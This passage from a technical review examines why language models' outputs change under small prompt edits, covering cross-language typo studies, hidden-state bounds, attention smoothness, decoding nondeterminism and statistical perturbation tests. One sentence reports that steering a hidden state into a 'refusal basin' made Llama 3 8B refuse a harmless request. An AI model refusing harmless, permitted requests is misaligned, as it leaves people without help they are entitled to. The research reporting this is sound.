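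| 1 billion | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| 3 billion | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| 13 billion | 5.3 | 4.2 |

However, the English text contained more typing errors. The procedure misspelled 4,475 verbs in English, against 2,537 in German, 2,240 in Spanish and 2,227 in French. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues suggest that this explains the larger loss in English, since a sentence's meaning depends heavily on its verbs. The procedure also misspelled a larger share of all words in English (14%) than in Spanish (11%) or Hindi (9%).

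A rough correction is to divide each loss by the percentage of words damaged. For the largest mT5 model, this gives a loss of 0.38 points per 1% of words damaged in both English and Spanish, and 0.55 in Hindi. For mBERT, the smallest model, it gives 0.76 in English, 0.74 in Spanish and 0.46 in German. The correction removes almost all of the gap between English and Spanish, but English still loses more than German in mBERT. It also assumes that every damaged word is equally important, which is doubtful given the figures for verbs.

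Some of the misspellings are real words with a different meaning. For example, one changes the German "hören" (hear) to "hörten" (heard). When the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, such an edit could change the correct answer, and a model that answered correctly for the edited text would then be marked wrong.

English did not stand out in the same way on the other two tasks. When the models looked for names in a text, English had the largest loss in five of the nine, but the errors for this task came from a keyboard simulator instead of Wikipedia. When the models sorted requests by purpose, English had the largest loss in only one. The finding about English therefore comes mainly from XNLI, which was the most sensitive of the three tasks in this study but relatively robust in the MulTypo tests.

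### Models that should notice the edit

English was also the most sensitive language in a study of models that grade text. In *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*, Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to score titles and summaries in seven languages from 1 to 5, before and after the text was edited. Most of the edits were meant to make the text worse, for example by negating a statement, swapping one thing for another or repeating a phrase. They measured sensitivity by the average fall in the score.

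Most of the models reacted most strongly in English. GPT-3.5 was one exception, with its largest reactions in German for summaries and in Urdu for titles. When an edit negated part of a title and made it false, Gemini 1.5 Pro rightly lowered its score, by 3.05 points in English and 2.00 in Telugu. On a separate set of texts, its scores also correlated better with human judgments in English (0.77) than in Telugu (0.67). Chang and colleagues found that most of the models graded best in the language in which they were most sensitive.

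Deleting a word or phrase from a summary is the edit in this study that most resembles an explainer's. It lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by 0.10 points in English and 0.17 in French, and GPT-3.5's by 0.16 in English and 0.40 in German, so English was not the most sensitive language for either model. These changes are small on a five-point scale and come from two older models, but they do not support the gSMILE claim either.

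*Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) reports that accuracy varied more across question languages when the system prompt (the general instructions that come before a question) was in English than when it was in the question's own language. This does not show that English is more sensitive to typing errors, because the comparison does not measure the effect of editing an English prompt.

### A comparison that would answer the question

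These studies cannot be combined into one ranking of languages because they measured different things. Zhao and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when users mistype, and Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues measured how much they lose on a particular and uneven set of Wikipedia errors. Chang and colleagues tested how well models recognise damaged text. The claim in the gSMILE paper is about how much the output for one prompt changes when the meaning stays almost the same. Accuracy over a whole benchmark can hide such changes, as it can when the prompt's format changes.

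A direct test could use the same questions in every language, as *TokSuite* does, but with many more than 40 of them. Researchers would misspell the corresponding word in each version of a question, such as "capital" in "the capital of France" and its translations. Native speakers would reject any misspelling that forms another word or hides the intended one. If a misspelling turns an English word from one token into two, the misspelling in the other language should do the same, and the two prompts should have similar lengths. Researchers could also add a control like that of Tsuji and colleagues, splitting the correctly spelled word into as many tokens as the misspelled one, to measure how much of any difference comes from the split alone.

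It would also help to check that the edits are about equally large by some other measure. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) compared different kinds of error that changed English prompts by similar amounts, measured by shared strings of characters or by a numerical representation of meaning. They found that spelling errors did more harm than clumsy phrasing. This check is harder across languages because one changed letter is a larger share of a short word than of a long one, and a program that measures meaning may itself work better in English.

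To measure the change in output, researchers could use questions with numbered options, so that the possible answers are the same few tokens in every language. They would record the model's probability for each option before and after the edit. If $P_{j\ell}$ is the set of probabilities for question $j$ in language $\ell$, and $P'_{j\ell}$ is the set after the edit, the change is
$$\Delta_{j\ell}=D(P_{j\ell},P'_{j\ell})$$
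where $D$ is a distance between distributions, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The average of $\Delta_{j,\text{English}}-\Delta_{j\ell}$ over all questions would be positive if English were more sensitive than language $\ell$. Using the probabilities instead of generated answers would avoid randomness from sampling. The analysis would still have to account for the model's confidence, since a model that gives one option a probability of 0.99 in English and 0.60 in Bengali may show a smaller change in English for that reason alone.

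Matching limits which words can be tested. GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps about 80% of English words whole but only 29% of Turkish ones, so a test limited to single-token words would cover most English words but only the more common Turkish ones. Researchers could use it to learn whether a model handles English differently when the edits are alike, but they would need a second sample of ordinary, unmatched errors to learn which language's users see larger changes in practice.

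Explainers need one more test because they usually delete words instead of misspelling them, and one word can carry more meaning in some languages than in others. Deleting "saatteki" from a Turkish question removes what English expresses with "in" and "hours". If only one of those words is deleted from the English version, the results may differ because the Turkish question lost more of its meaning. The test should therefore delete both English words at once.

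## What happens to hidden states when a prompt is reworded

A language model looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, and every layer of the network then updates this vector. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state, or activation. In each layer, a step called attention mixes in information from other positions, and a second step then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at the last position to compute the probability of every possible next token.

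Rewording a prompt can therefore affect the first token of an answer only by changing that final vector. Several groups have tried to explain prompt sensitivity by studying how the vector changes. Their measurements don't involve random sampling and mostly concern the next token, although a change in that token can alter everything that follows.

### The Taylor bound

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the log-probability of a token $y$ as a function of the hidden state $h$ at some layer. Let $h_0$ come from the original prompt and $h_1$ from the reworded one, with $\Delta h=h_1-h_0$. The gradient $\nabla_h$ lists how fast the log-probability changes as each number in $h$ changes. A first-order Taylor expansion gives
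$$\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)=\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)^{\top}\Delta h+O(\|\Delta h\|^2)$$
Liu and Chu drop the last term, arguing that prompts with the same meaning lie close together. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remaining product cannot exceed the length of the gradient times the length of $\Delta h$:
$$|\Delta\log\pi(y\mid h)|\le\|\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\|\cdot\|\Delta h\|$$

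If the gradient has length 0.05 and the hidden states are 70 apart (made-up but plausible numbers), the log-probability can change by up to 3.5, which changes the probability by a factor of about 33. A token's probability could fall from 0.9 to about 0.03.

Liu and Chu tested eleven models of up to 4 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama-3.2 families. They took 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks and put each question into twelve templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states for different versions of the same question grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but the product of the two still rose, as it did in all eleven models. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push rewordings apart instead of grouping them, and that this leaves the bound too high to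 ensure that the output stays steady.

Liu and Chu also edited one to three words of each prompt. In most combinations of model and dataset, typing errors moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals or punctuation, and then by synonyms. In *Brittlebench*, damaged words also usually lowered accuracy more than paraphrases did. Liu and Chu attribute the effect of typing errors on hidden states to changes in how words are split into tokens. Their results for edits to the template are harder to use, because the main text and the appendix contradict each other on whether synonyms move the hidden states more than added and reordered words do.

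Two further results connect the bound to actual changes in output. The first uses PromptSensiScore, which measures how often a model is right under one template and wrong under another. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also had a higher score. But each family had only two or three models, which is too few to establish a trend.

The second is an intervention in which Liu and Chu ran one version of a prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from another version, and let the model continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average difference in log-probability between versions was 2.49, a factor of 12 in probability. The difference fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 at halfway, and to 0.73 at three quarters.

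### Problems with the argument

A high bound does not guarantee a large change in log-probability. To first order, the log-probability changes only to the extent that $\Delta h$ points along the gradient. Two random directions in a space of 3,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.018, which would reduce the change of 3.5 in the example to 0.06. In their appendix, Liu and Chu tracked the probability of a random digit instead of an answer letter, and found that the bound was higher but the log-probability changed much less.

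The growth of the bound from layer to layer also cannot explain the sensitivity. The difference in output between two prompts is the same whichever layer the hidden states come from, so if the bound held at every layer, only its lowest value would matter.

The bound does not hold at every layer, because it ignores the other positions in the prompt. Two Llama prompts that end in "Answer:" have identical embeddings at the last position, so the distance and the bound there are both zero. Their outputs can still differ, because attention later brings in information from the other words. This also explains some of the growth from 0 to 70, since the last position starts with only its own token and takes in the rest of the prompt layer by layer.

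Some of the distance between hidden states is also expected, because states that predict different next tokens should differ even if the question means the same. Only four of the twelve templates end in "Answer:". The others end with the last option or with an instruction, after which the model might well produce a line break instead of a letter. This may be one reason why the template explained more of the variation in the output scores than the question did in nine of the eleven models.

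Dropping the higher-order term can make the bound fail even in a simple case. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.99 and only one competitor, and a rewording shifts the gap between their scores by 10 in the competitor's favour. The slope at the starting point is 0.01, so the bound allows the log-probability to change by 0.1, but it actually changes by 5.4. A valid bound would need the steepest gradient anywhere on the line between the two hidden states, and the rest of the prompt would have to stay fixed. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors.

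The contrast with other neural networks is also weaker than it looks. Liu and Chu compare language models with ResNet-101, an image classifier in which pictures of the same category moved closer together through most of the network. They scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring distances, so the distance between two vectors depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them,
$$\|x_i-x_j\|=\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$$
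and cannot exceed 2. They used raw distances for the language models, and neither the main text nor the appendices contain a normalised version.

This matters because hidden states generally get longer from layer to layer, as Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) also discusses this growth. If two hidden states stayed 30 degrees apart while their length rose from 1 to 135, the distance between them would grow from about 0.5 to about 70. The growth affects the bound less, because where a model normalises the hidden state before using it, doubling the state's length halves the gradient, and the product of the two stays the same.

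Replacing a hidden state removes both the direction and the size of the difference, so the intervention cannot separate their effects. It is therefore not enough to confirm Liu and Chu's conclusion that distance causes sensitivity. Replacing the state after the last layer would make the outputs identical in any model, so we should expect larger reductions at deeper layers. The difference of 1.66 that remains after the earliest replacement is more informative, because it must come from the other positions.

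### Size, direction and how close the decision was

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, separated the size of hidden-state changes from their direction in two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly, rewrote each in six ways, and recorded which rewrites made the model answer incorrectly. This happened in 193 of 2,394 cases for Qwen.

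The margin, which is the gap in score between the right answer and its nearest competitor on the original prompt, was already a good predictor, even though it uses no information about the rewrite. Given one rewrite that failed and one that did not, the margin ranks them correctly 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A first-order prediction from the middle of the network, much like Liu and Chu's, ranked them correctly only 68% of the time.

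Distance does carry some information. Adding the size of the hidden-state shift and its growth between two late layers raised the figure from 87% to 95%, although Hu and colleagues chose those layers using the same benchmark. When they compared rewrites of the same question, the one that failed had the larger shift 68% of the time.

The strongest evidence that a rewording's effect depends on the direction it moves the hidden state, and not just the distance, comes from 72 failed rewrites. Hu and colleagues moved the hidden state in a late layer halfway back towards the state from the original prompt. This raised the margin by 2.15 on average and corrected 51% of the answers, while random moves of the same length raised it by 0.01 and corrected fewer than 3%.

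They also measured the two errors that the Taylor argument leaves out, using 601 pairs of original and rewritten questions from ReClor, a test of logical reading. Inserting the hidden state from the rewritten prompt's last position at layer 54 of 64 changed the margin by 0.90 on average, and the gradient's prediction of this change was off by 0.18. The full rewrite changed the margin by 1.15, which differed from the effect of inserting the state by 0.39. A linear approximation therefore works fairly well near the output, and leaving out the other positions causes the larger error.

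Even the direction that matters depends on the rest of the prompt. Hu and colleagues tested four orders of the answer options and found 32 rewrites that caused an error under at least one. Of these, 28 caused an error under only one order, and none under all four. An explainer that tests a rewording under a single order could easily give it a high score that does not apply to the other orders.

### How steep attention can be

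The gradient at one point is a poor guide to the effect of large moves, so a natural alternative is to bound how steep the model can be anywhere. This bound is the Lipschitz constant $L$ from the definition of local smoothness. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention has no such constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

A one-dimensional version shows why. Let the inputs be $x_1,\dots,x_N$. The output at position $i$ is a weighted average of all the inputs, where the weight of $x_j$ is proportional to $\exp(a x_i x_j)$ and $a$ is a constant learned in training. If $x_i=0$, all the weights are equal, and the slope of the output with respect to $x_i$ is
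$$\frac{1}{N}+a\operatorname{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N).$$
With $a=1$ and inputs of 0, 10 and -10, the slope at the first position is 67. With 0, 100 and -100, it is 6,667. A slight change in $x_i$ shifts the weight towards one of the extremes, and the average moves more when the extremes are further apart.

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that normalisation in real models keeps the vectors that enter attention within a fixed radius $R$. For the kind of attention used in text generators, where each position draws only on itself and earlier ones, they proved that the constant is at most
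$$\sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\left(\|A\|^2R^4(n+1)+n\right)^{1/2}$$
where $n$ is the number of tokens, and $A$ and $V$ are matrices learned in training. For long texts this bound grows like $\sqrt{n}$, partly because one token can influence many positions. If $n$ positions all copy the vector of one token, moving that vector by 1 moves each of the $n$ outputs by 1. The total distance is then $\sqrt{n}$, even though the output at the last position has moved by only 1.

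Castin and colleagues found that, on passages of up to 100 tokens, the constant near a given text grew more slowly, roughly like $n^{1/4}$. At that rate, making a text sixteen times as long would double the constant, rather than quadruple it as in the worst case. In pretrained GPT-2, however, the constant could grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, links this constant to the sensitivity of models to attacks on individual tokens. The link is loose because the constant only sets an upper limit on the change. For a whole network, the limit is too large to be informative, because the standard method multiplies the constants of the layers. With 28 layers and a constant of 2 each, the limit is about 268 million. The theorem also compares sequences of equal length, so it does not apply when an explainer deletes a word. The results on attention show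 that steep responses are possible, especially in long prompts, but do not identify the edits that trigger them.

### Irregular tokens

Another explanation starts with the embeddings. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether a model's token embeddings lie on a manifold, a shape that looks flat up close, like the surface of a ball. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point roughly quadruples the number of neighbours, because the area quadruples. In $d$ dimensions, it multiplies the number by about $2^d$. Robinson and colleagues counted each token's neighbours at increasing radii and looked for sudden changes in the rate of growth.

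| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens that failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 |

In GPT-2, the irregular tokens could only begin a word, and in Pythia nearly all were word fragments. Robinson and colleagues predict that a prompt containing such a token will produce less stable responses than an equivalent prompt without one. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a typical transformer (the kind of network these models use) carries the irregularities through to its output. By one of their two estimates, these conditions require at least 97 tokens of output from Mistral.

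On present evidence, this can explain only a small part of prompt sensitivity. About 0.1% of each vocabulary failed the test, while the format changes in FormatSpread and the misspellings in *Brittlebench* involve many kinds of ordinary tokens. The true number of irregular tokens could be higher, because a token can pass the test and still be irregular. Irregular tokens could also appear in text more often than 0.1% suggests if some of them are common. Robinson and colleagues point to ":" in Mistral as a possible irregularity, which is intriguing because removing two colons changed accuracy so much in one FormatSpread task. But they did not measure any model's responses and leave that to future experiments.

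The reasoning also has a gap. The network computes a continuous function of the embeddings, wherever they lie. An irregular arrangement affects which vectors count as a token's neighbours, but does not by itself make the output change abruptly when one vector replaces another. The theorem proves that the structure is preserved in the output, but does not estimate how much the response changes.

### Flat regions with sharp boundaries

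The last explanation best fits the observation that most edits have little effect while a few have a large one. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very". Let $A$ and $B$ be the hidden states of the two prompts at the last position after the first layer. Janiak and colleagues replaced $A$ with
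$$A+\alpha(B-A)$$
for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final hidden state moved.

In Qwen2-0.5B, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. The hidden states of the two prompts seemed to lie in separate flat regions with a sharp boundary between them. When the last words had similar roles, as with "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models. The outputs of models with random weights changed almost linearly, which shows that the boundaries are a product of training.

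More recent experiments avoid the problem of raw distances by rotating a hidden state while keeping its length fixed. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found flat regions in all six models they tested this way, which ranged from 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The output started to change at smaller angles when the rotation followed a single concept, such as wealth or gender, than when it followed a mixture of two. The difference was modest. By their typical estimate, the sine of the angle has to be about 5% larger for an even mixture of two concepts that have equal effects on their own.

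Finlayson and colleagues traced circles through pairs of hidden states from real text and measured how much several layers stretched each part of each circle. The states lay in separate basins, regions that the layers stretched relatively little, with a strongly stretched barrier between them. Artificial states with similar statistics mostly shared one basin. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, one pair of basins corresponded to refusing and complying. Pushing a single token's hidden state into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request.

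These boundaries would make both a Taylor expansion and a linear surrogate unreliable. Inside a flat region the gradient is close to zero, so a first-order bound would be low even just short of a boundary. The effects of separate edits also would not add up, as a linear surrogate assumes they do. Suppose the boundary is half a unit away and two edits each move the hidden state 0.4 units towards it. Neither edit has much effect alone, but together they cross the boundary, so removing one word at a time would miss the jump.

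It is less certain whether ordinary rewordings cross such boundaries. The intermediate states in these experiments are artificial, since no prompt produces a hidden state halfway between "very" and "in". Most of the pairs were unrelated texts, and for the few similar prompts that Janiak and colleagues examined in Qwen2-0.5B, the output changed gradually. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in larger Qwen2 models. They suspect this is because more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. A direct test would interpolate between the hidden states of a prompt and its paraphrases, and check whether the paraphrases that change the answer are the ones separated from the prompt by a boundary.

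## How one changed token alters the rest of an answer

An edit that barely changes a model's probabilities can still change its answer completely. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next. A tiny shift in probabilities at one position can lead to a different token there, and the model then computes every later token from different text. Two runs of an identical prompt can diverge in the same way.

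### Two nearly equal tokens

A logit is the score a model gives a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,z_2,\dots$ into probabilities:
$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$
Suppose only two candidates have a realistic chance, token A with a logit of 2.00 and token B with 1.98. Their probabilities are 50.5% and 49.5%. An edit to the prompt then raises B's logit by 0.03 relative to A's, which puts B ahead by 0.01. The probability of A falls by 0.75 percentage points to 49.75%, and its log-probability falls by only 0.015.

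The effect on the text depends on how the program picks tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the answer starts with A before the edit and B after it. Random sampling picks each token in proportion to its probability, so A starts 50.5% of answers before the edit and 49.75% after it. Detecting that difference would take tens of thousands of answers to each prompt. A setting called the temperature, which divides every logit by a fixed number before the softmax, covers the range between these two methods. A temperature of 1 leaves the logits unchanged, and a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding. At 0.01, the same edit lowers the probability of A from 88% to 27%.

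*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for the greedy choice to change. If A was the top token, $z(v)$ is the original logit of token $v$, and $\Delta z(v)$ is the change in that logit, the choice changes when some other token $v$ satisfies
$$\Delta z(v)-\Delta z(A)>z(A)-z(v)$$
In the example, the left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.02. The top token's lead therefore matters as much as the size of the shift, which fits Hu and colleagues' finding that the margin on the original prompt predicts errors well.

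The longer an answer is, the more likely a small shift in the logits is to change at least one token. If the shift has a 1 in 500 chance of reversing the greedy choice at each position, independently of the others, about 63% of 500-token answers will change. After the first changed token, the two runs are continuing different texts, so later differences in the logits can be much larger than the first one. Whether the meaning changes depends on which tokens are swapped. An answer that begins with "No" instead of "Yes" will probably go on to argue the opposite, but one that begins with "It is" instead of "The answer is" may end up saying the same thing.

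### Identical prompts with different answers

Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, although in theory it should always give the same one. This happens because computers round numbers, and the result of a rounded sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

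The order of additions can vary because a server processes several users' prompts together in a batch. Thinking Machines Lab explained in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) that the programs doing the arithmetic divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had instead attributed the variation to the timing of parallel threads on the graphics processor. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because the order of steps in the usual computation doesn't depend on which thread finishes first. Du and colleagues also got identical outputs from repeated runs when they kept the hardware, number format and batch size the same.

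Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer, and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The most common answer appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match exactly less than 8% of the time. An explainer that compared single answers word for word would therefore report an effect for more than 92% of edits that had none.

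Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences affect benchmark results. They ran four models with greedy decoding under all twelve combinations of two graphics processor types, two processor counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation across these combinations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. BF16 is a common 16-bit number format, and FP32 is a more precise 32-bit one.

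| Model | Accuracy in BF16 (points) | Accuracy in FP32 (points) | Answer length in BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 119 |

The two DeepSeek models reason at length before answering, and Yuan and colleagues let them write up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the others. Their answers therefore had many more chances to diverge and could differ more in length. Each AIME problem is also worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the first model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points, although more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere, compared with only 2.2% in FP32.

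The number format limits how finely a computer can represent a logit. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125, while the steps in FP32 are about two millionths. In BF16, logits of 20.00 and 19.98 would both become 20, which turns a narrow lead into a tie. Yuan and colleagues give a case in which a model had to choose between "know" and "have". Their probabilities were 49.75% and 43.91% in one run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in another. The gap between their logits shrank from 0.125 to almost nothing, a change of one BF16 rounding step for logits between 16 and 32.

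Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on the same hardware. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 49% and 100% of greedy answers differed. Outside the Qwen family, the median first difference came after 34 to 50 tokens. In TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, changing the format typically moved each logit by 0.026, so the shift of 0.03 in the example above is realistic. The rounding error in the hidden states was about the same whether or not an answer changed, but the top token's lead was smaller in the answers that changed. In 30 of the 59 mathematics answers that changed, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16.

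Final results changed less often than the wording. TinyLlama's final number matched on 58% of the mathematics questions, while the whole text matched on 41%. On a programming benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B's programs both passed or both failed 97.6% of the time, although only 26.2% of the texts were identical.

As with changes of template, individual answers changed even when average accuracy barely did. On 100 mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was 27% in one format and 28% in the other, yet 19 answers changed between right and wrong. For Llama-3.2-3B, which got 66% right, only 2% did. Numerical variation could therefore explain some of the changes between right and wrong that Hua and colleagues found across templates under greedy decoding, but the results for these two models differ too much to say how many.

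Numerical variation persists under random sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that token probabilities vary significantly between runs when they lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less near 0 or 1. This is because of softmax, through which a shift of 0.03 in one logit moves a probability of 0.5 by about 0.0075, but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.0003. However, the same shift changes the log-probability of a token with a probability of 0.01 by about 0.03, twice as much as for a token at 0.5. Explanations based on log-probabilities will therefore contain the most numerical noise for low-probability tokens.

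This variation can be removed, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test, the time needed for 1,000 answers rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a later version. That version also lets users fix the random seed of each request, which makes sampled answers repeatable as well. Anyone who runs an open model can use these remedies, but users of a commercial service depend on what the provider offers.

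### Repeated runs as a baseline

An explainer that compares generated answers should count a difference as an effect of the edit only if it exceeds the difference between repeated runs of the unedited prompt. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. Two answers to the same prompt then differ with probability $2\times0.6\times0.4=0.48$. If an edit lowers the share of "yes" to 50%, an answer to the original prompt and an answer to the edited one differ half the time, only two percentage points more than before. If an explainer removed thirty irrelevant words one at a time and ran each prompt once, the answer would differ from the original about 14 times on average.

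A regression averages out some of this noise. Suppose the explainer keeps each word with probability 0.5 and records one "yes" or "no" for each mask. A word's coefficient is then roughly the share of "yes" answers with the word minus the share without it. For an irrelevant word, the standard error of this difference is about 0.10 with 100 masks, the default in Interpreto, and 0.014 with 5,000, the default in LIME. The choice of software could therefore affect whether a word with no effect appears to have one.

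Random variation in sampled answers also lowers R², even when the effects of the words are perfectly additive. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.8 when a certain word is present and 0.4 when it is absent, whatever the other words are. A linear surrogate can fit these probabilities exactly, so R² would be 1 if the explainer recorded the probability of "yes" for each mask. If it records one sampled answer per mask instead, R² cannot be expected to exceed about 0.17, because most of the variation comes from the sampling. A poor fit to sampled answers is therefore not enough to show that the words interact.

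A baseline from repeated runs is less helpful when greedy decoding is fully repeatable. The runs never differ, so every changed answer exceeds the baseline, even one caused by a shift of 0.03 between two nearly equally likely tokens. The edit did change the answer, but almost any other edit could have done the same. Repeatability removes the noise, but a changed answer is still not a good measure of how much a word matters. Measuring that requires the token probabilities or a sample of several answers.

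### Testing whether an edit has an effect

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, turn the comparison with repeated runs into a statistical test, which they call distribution-based perturbation analysis.

1. Generate $k$ answers to the original prompt and $k$ to the edited one.
2. Use an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and measure the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors.
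3. Collect the similarities between pairs of original answers in a set $P_0$, and those between an original and an edited answer in a set $P_1$. With $k=20$, there are 190 pairs in $P_0$ and 400 in $P_1$.
4. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $P_0$ and $P_1$. This is the effect size, $T$.
5. Pool the $2k$ answers, split them at random into two new groups of $k$, and calculate the divergence again. Repeat this $B$ times.

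If the edit had no effect, the label "edited" is arbitrary, and a random split of the answers should often give a divergence as large as the real one. The p-value is
$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random splits with a divergence of at least }T}{1+B}$$
The test shuffles whole answers rather than similarities because similarities that involve the same answer are not independent. It also needs more than a handful of answers, because with three per prompt there are only 20 ways to split them, and even the most extreme result would occur by chance 1 time in 20.

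Rauba and colleagues put instructions such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles to leave the answers mostly unchanged, and four other roles (a comedian, a robot from the future, a conference reviewer and a child) to change them. The table shows how many roles in each group had a significant effect at the 5% level.

| Model | Medical roles (of 4) | Other roles (of 4) |
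|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1 |
| SmolLM-135M | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 0 |
| MagicPrompt | 0 | 0 |

Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models did not show the expected pattern, but Llama-3.1-8B showed it as clearly as GPT-3.5 did. Of the 72 tests, 18 were significant, compared with the three or four expected if no role had any effect. The effect sizes alone would have been hard to interpret. For GPT-4, the child role's effect size of 0.27 was not significant, but the conference reviewer's 0.28 was. Values around 0.2 were common even without a detectable effect, because two finite samples always differ a little.

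Their earlier paper on the method, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* by Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), tested paraphrases with the same meaning. The share of paraphrases that had a significant effect was 5% for GPT-3.5, 15% for GPT-4, 25% for Llama-3.1-8B and 45% for MagicPrompt. A test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 5% of the time when there is no effect, so the GPT-3.5 result is what we would expect if paraphrasing did not affect that model. The GPT-4 figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

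The outcome depends heavily on how the analyst measures similarity. None of the medical roles significantly affected GPT-3.5 with the embedding model used for the main results, but all eight roles did with each of three other embedding models. All eight also had significant effects when Rauba and colleagues replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the energy distance. They describe the significance results as fairly consistent across distance measures, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. "Act as a doctor" may well have a small but real effect that some versions of the test are too weak to detect. A significant result shows only that an effect probably exists, so someone explaining the model's behavior would still need the effect size to judge whether it matters.

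### Testing every word

In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) use the same idea for attribution. They replace each word with synonyms, generate 40 answers per prompt at temperature 1, and score the word by the average energy distance between the original and edited answers. In their clinical example, a description of a patient with heart failure, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, though a map of the scores would still have shaded some words darker than others.

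Rauba and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model is stable, but the test may have been too weak. They average the p-values of a word's synonyms and compare the average with 0.05. For three independent tests of a word with no effect, the average falls below 0.05 only about 0.06% of the time, so the procedure is far stricter than it appears. A word could fail the test even if one synonym clearly changes the answers, because the other two do not.

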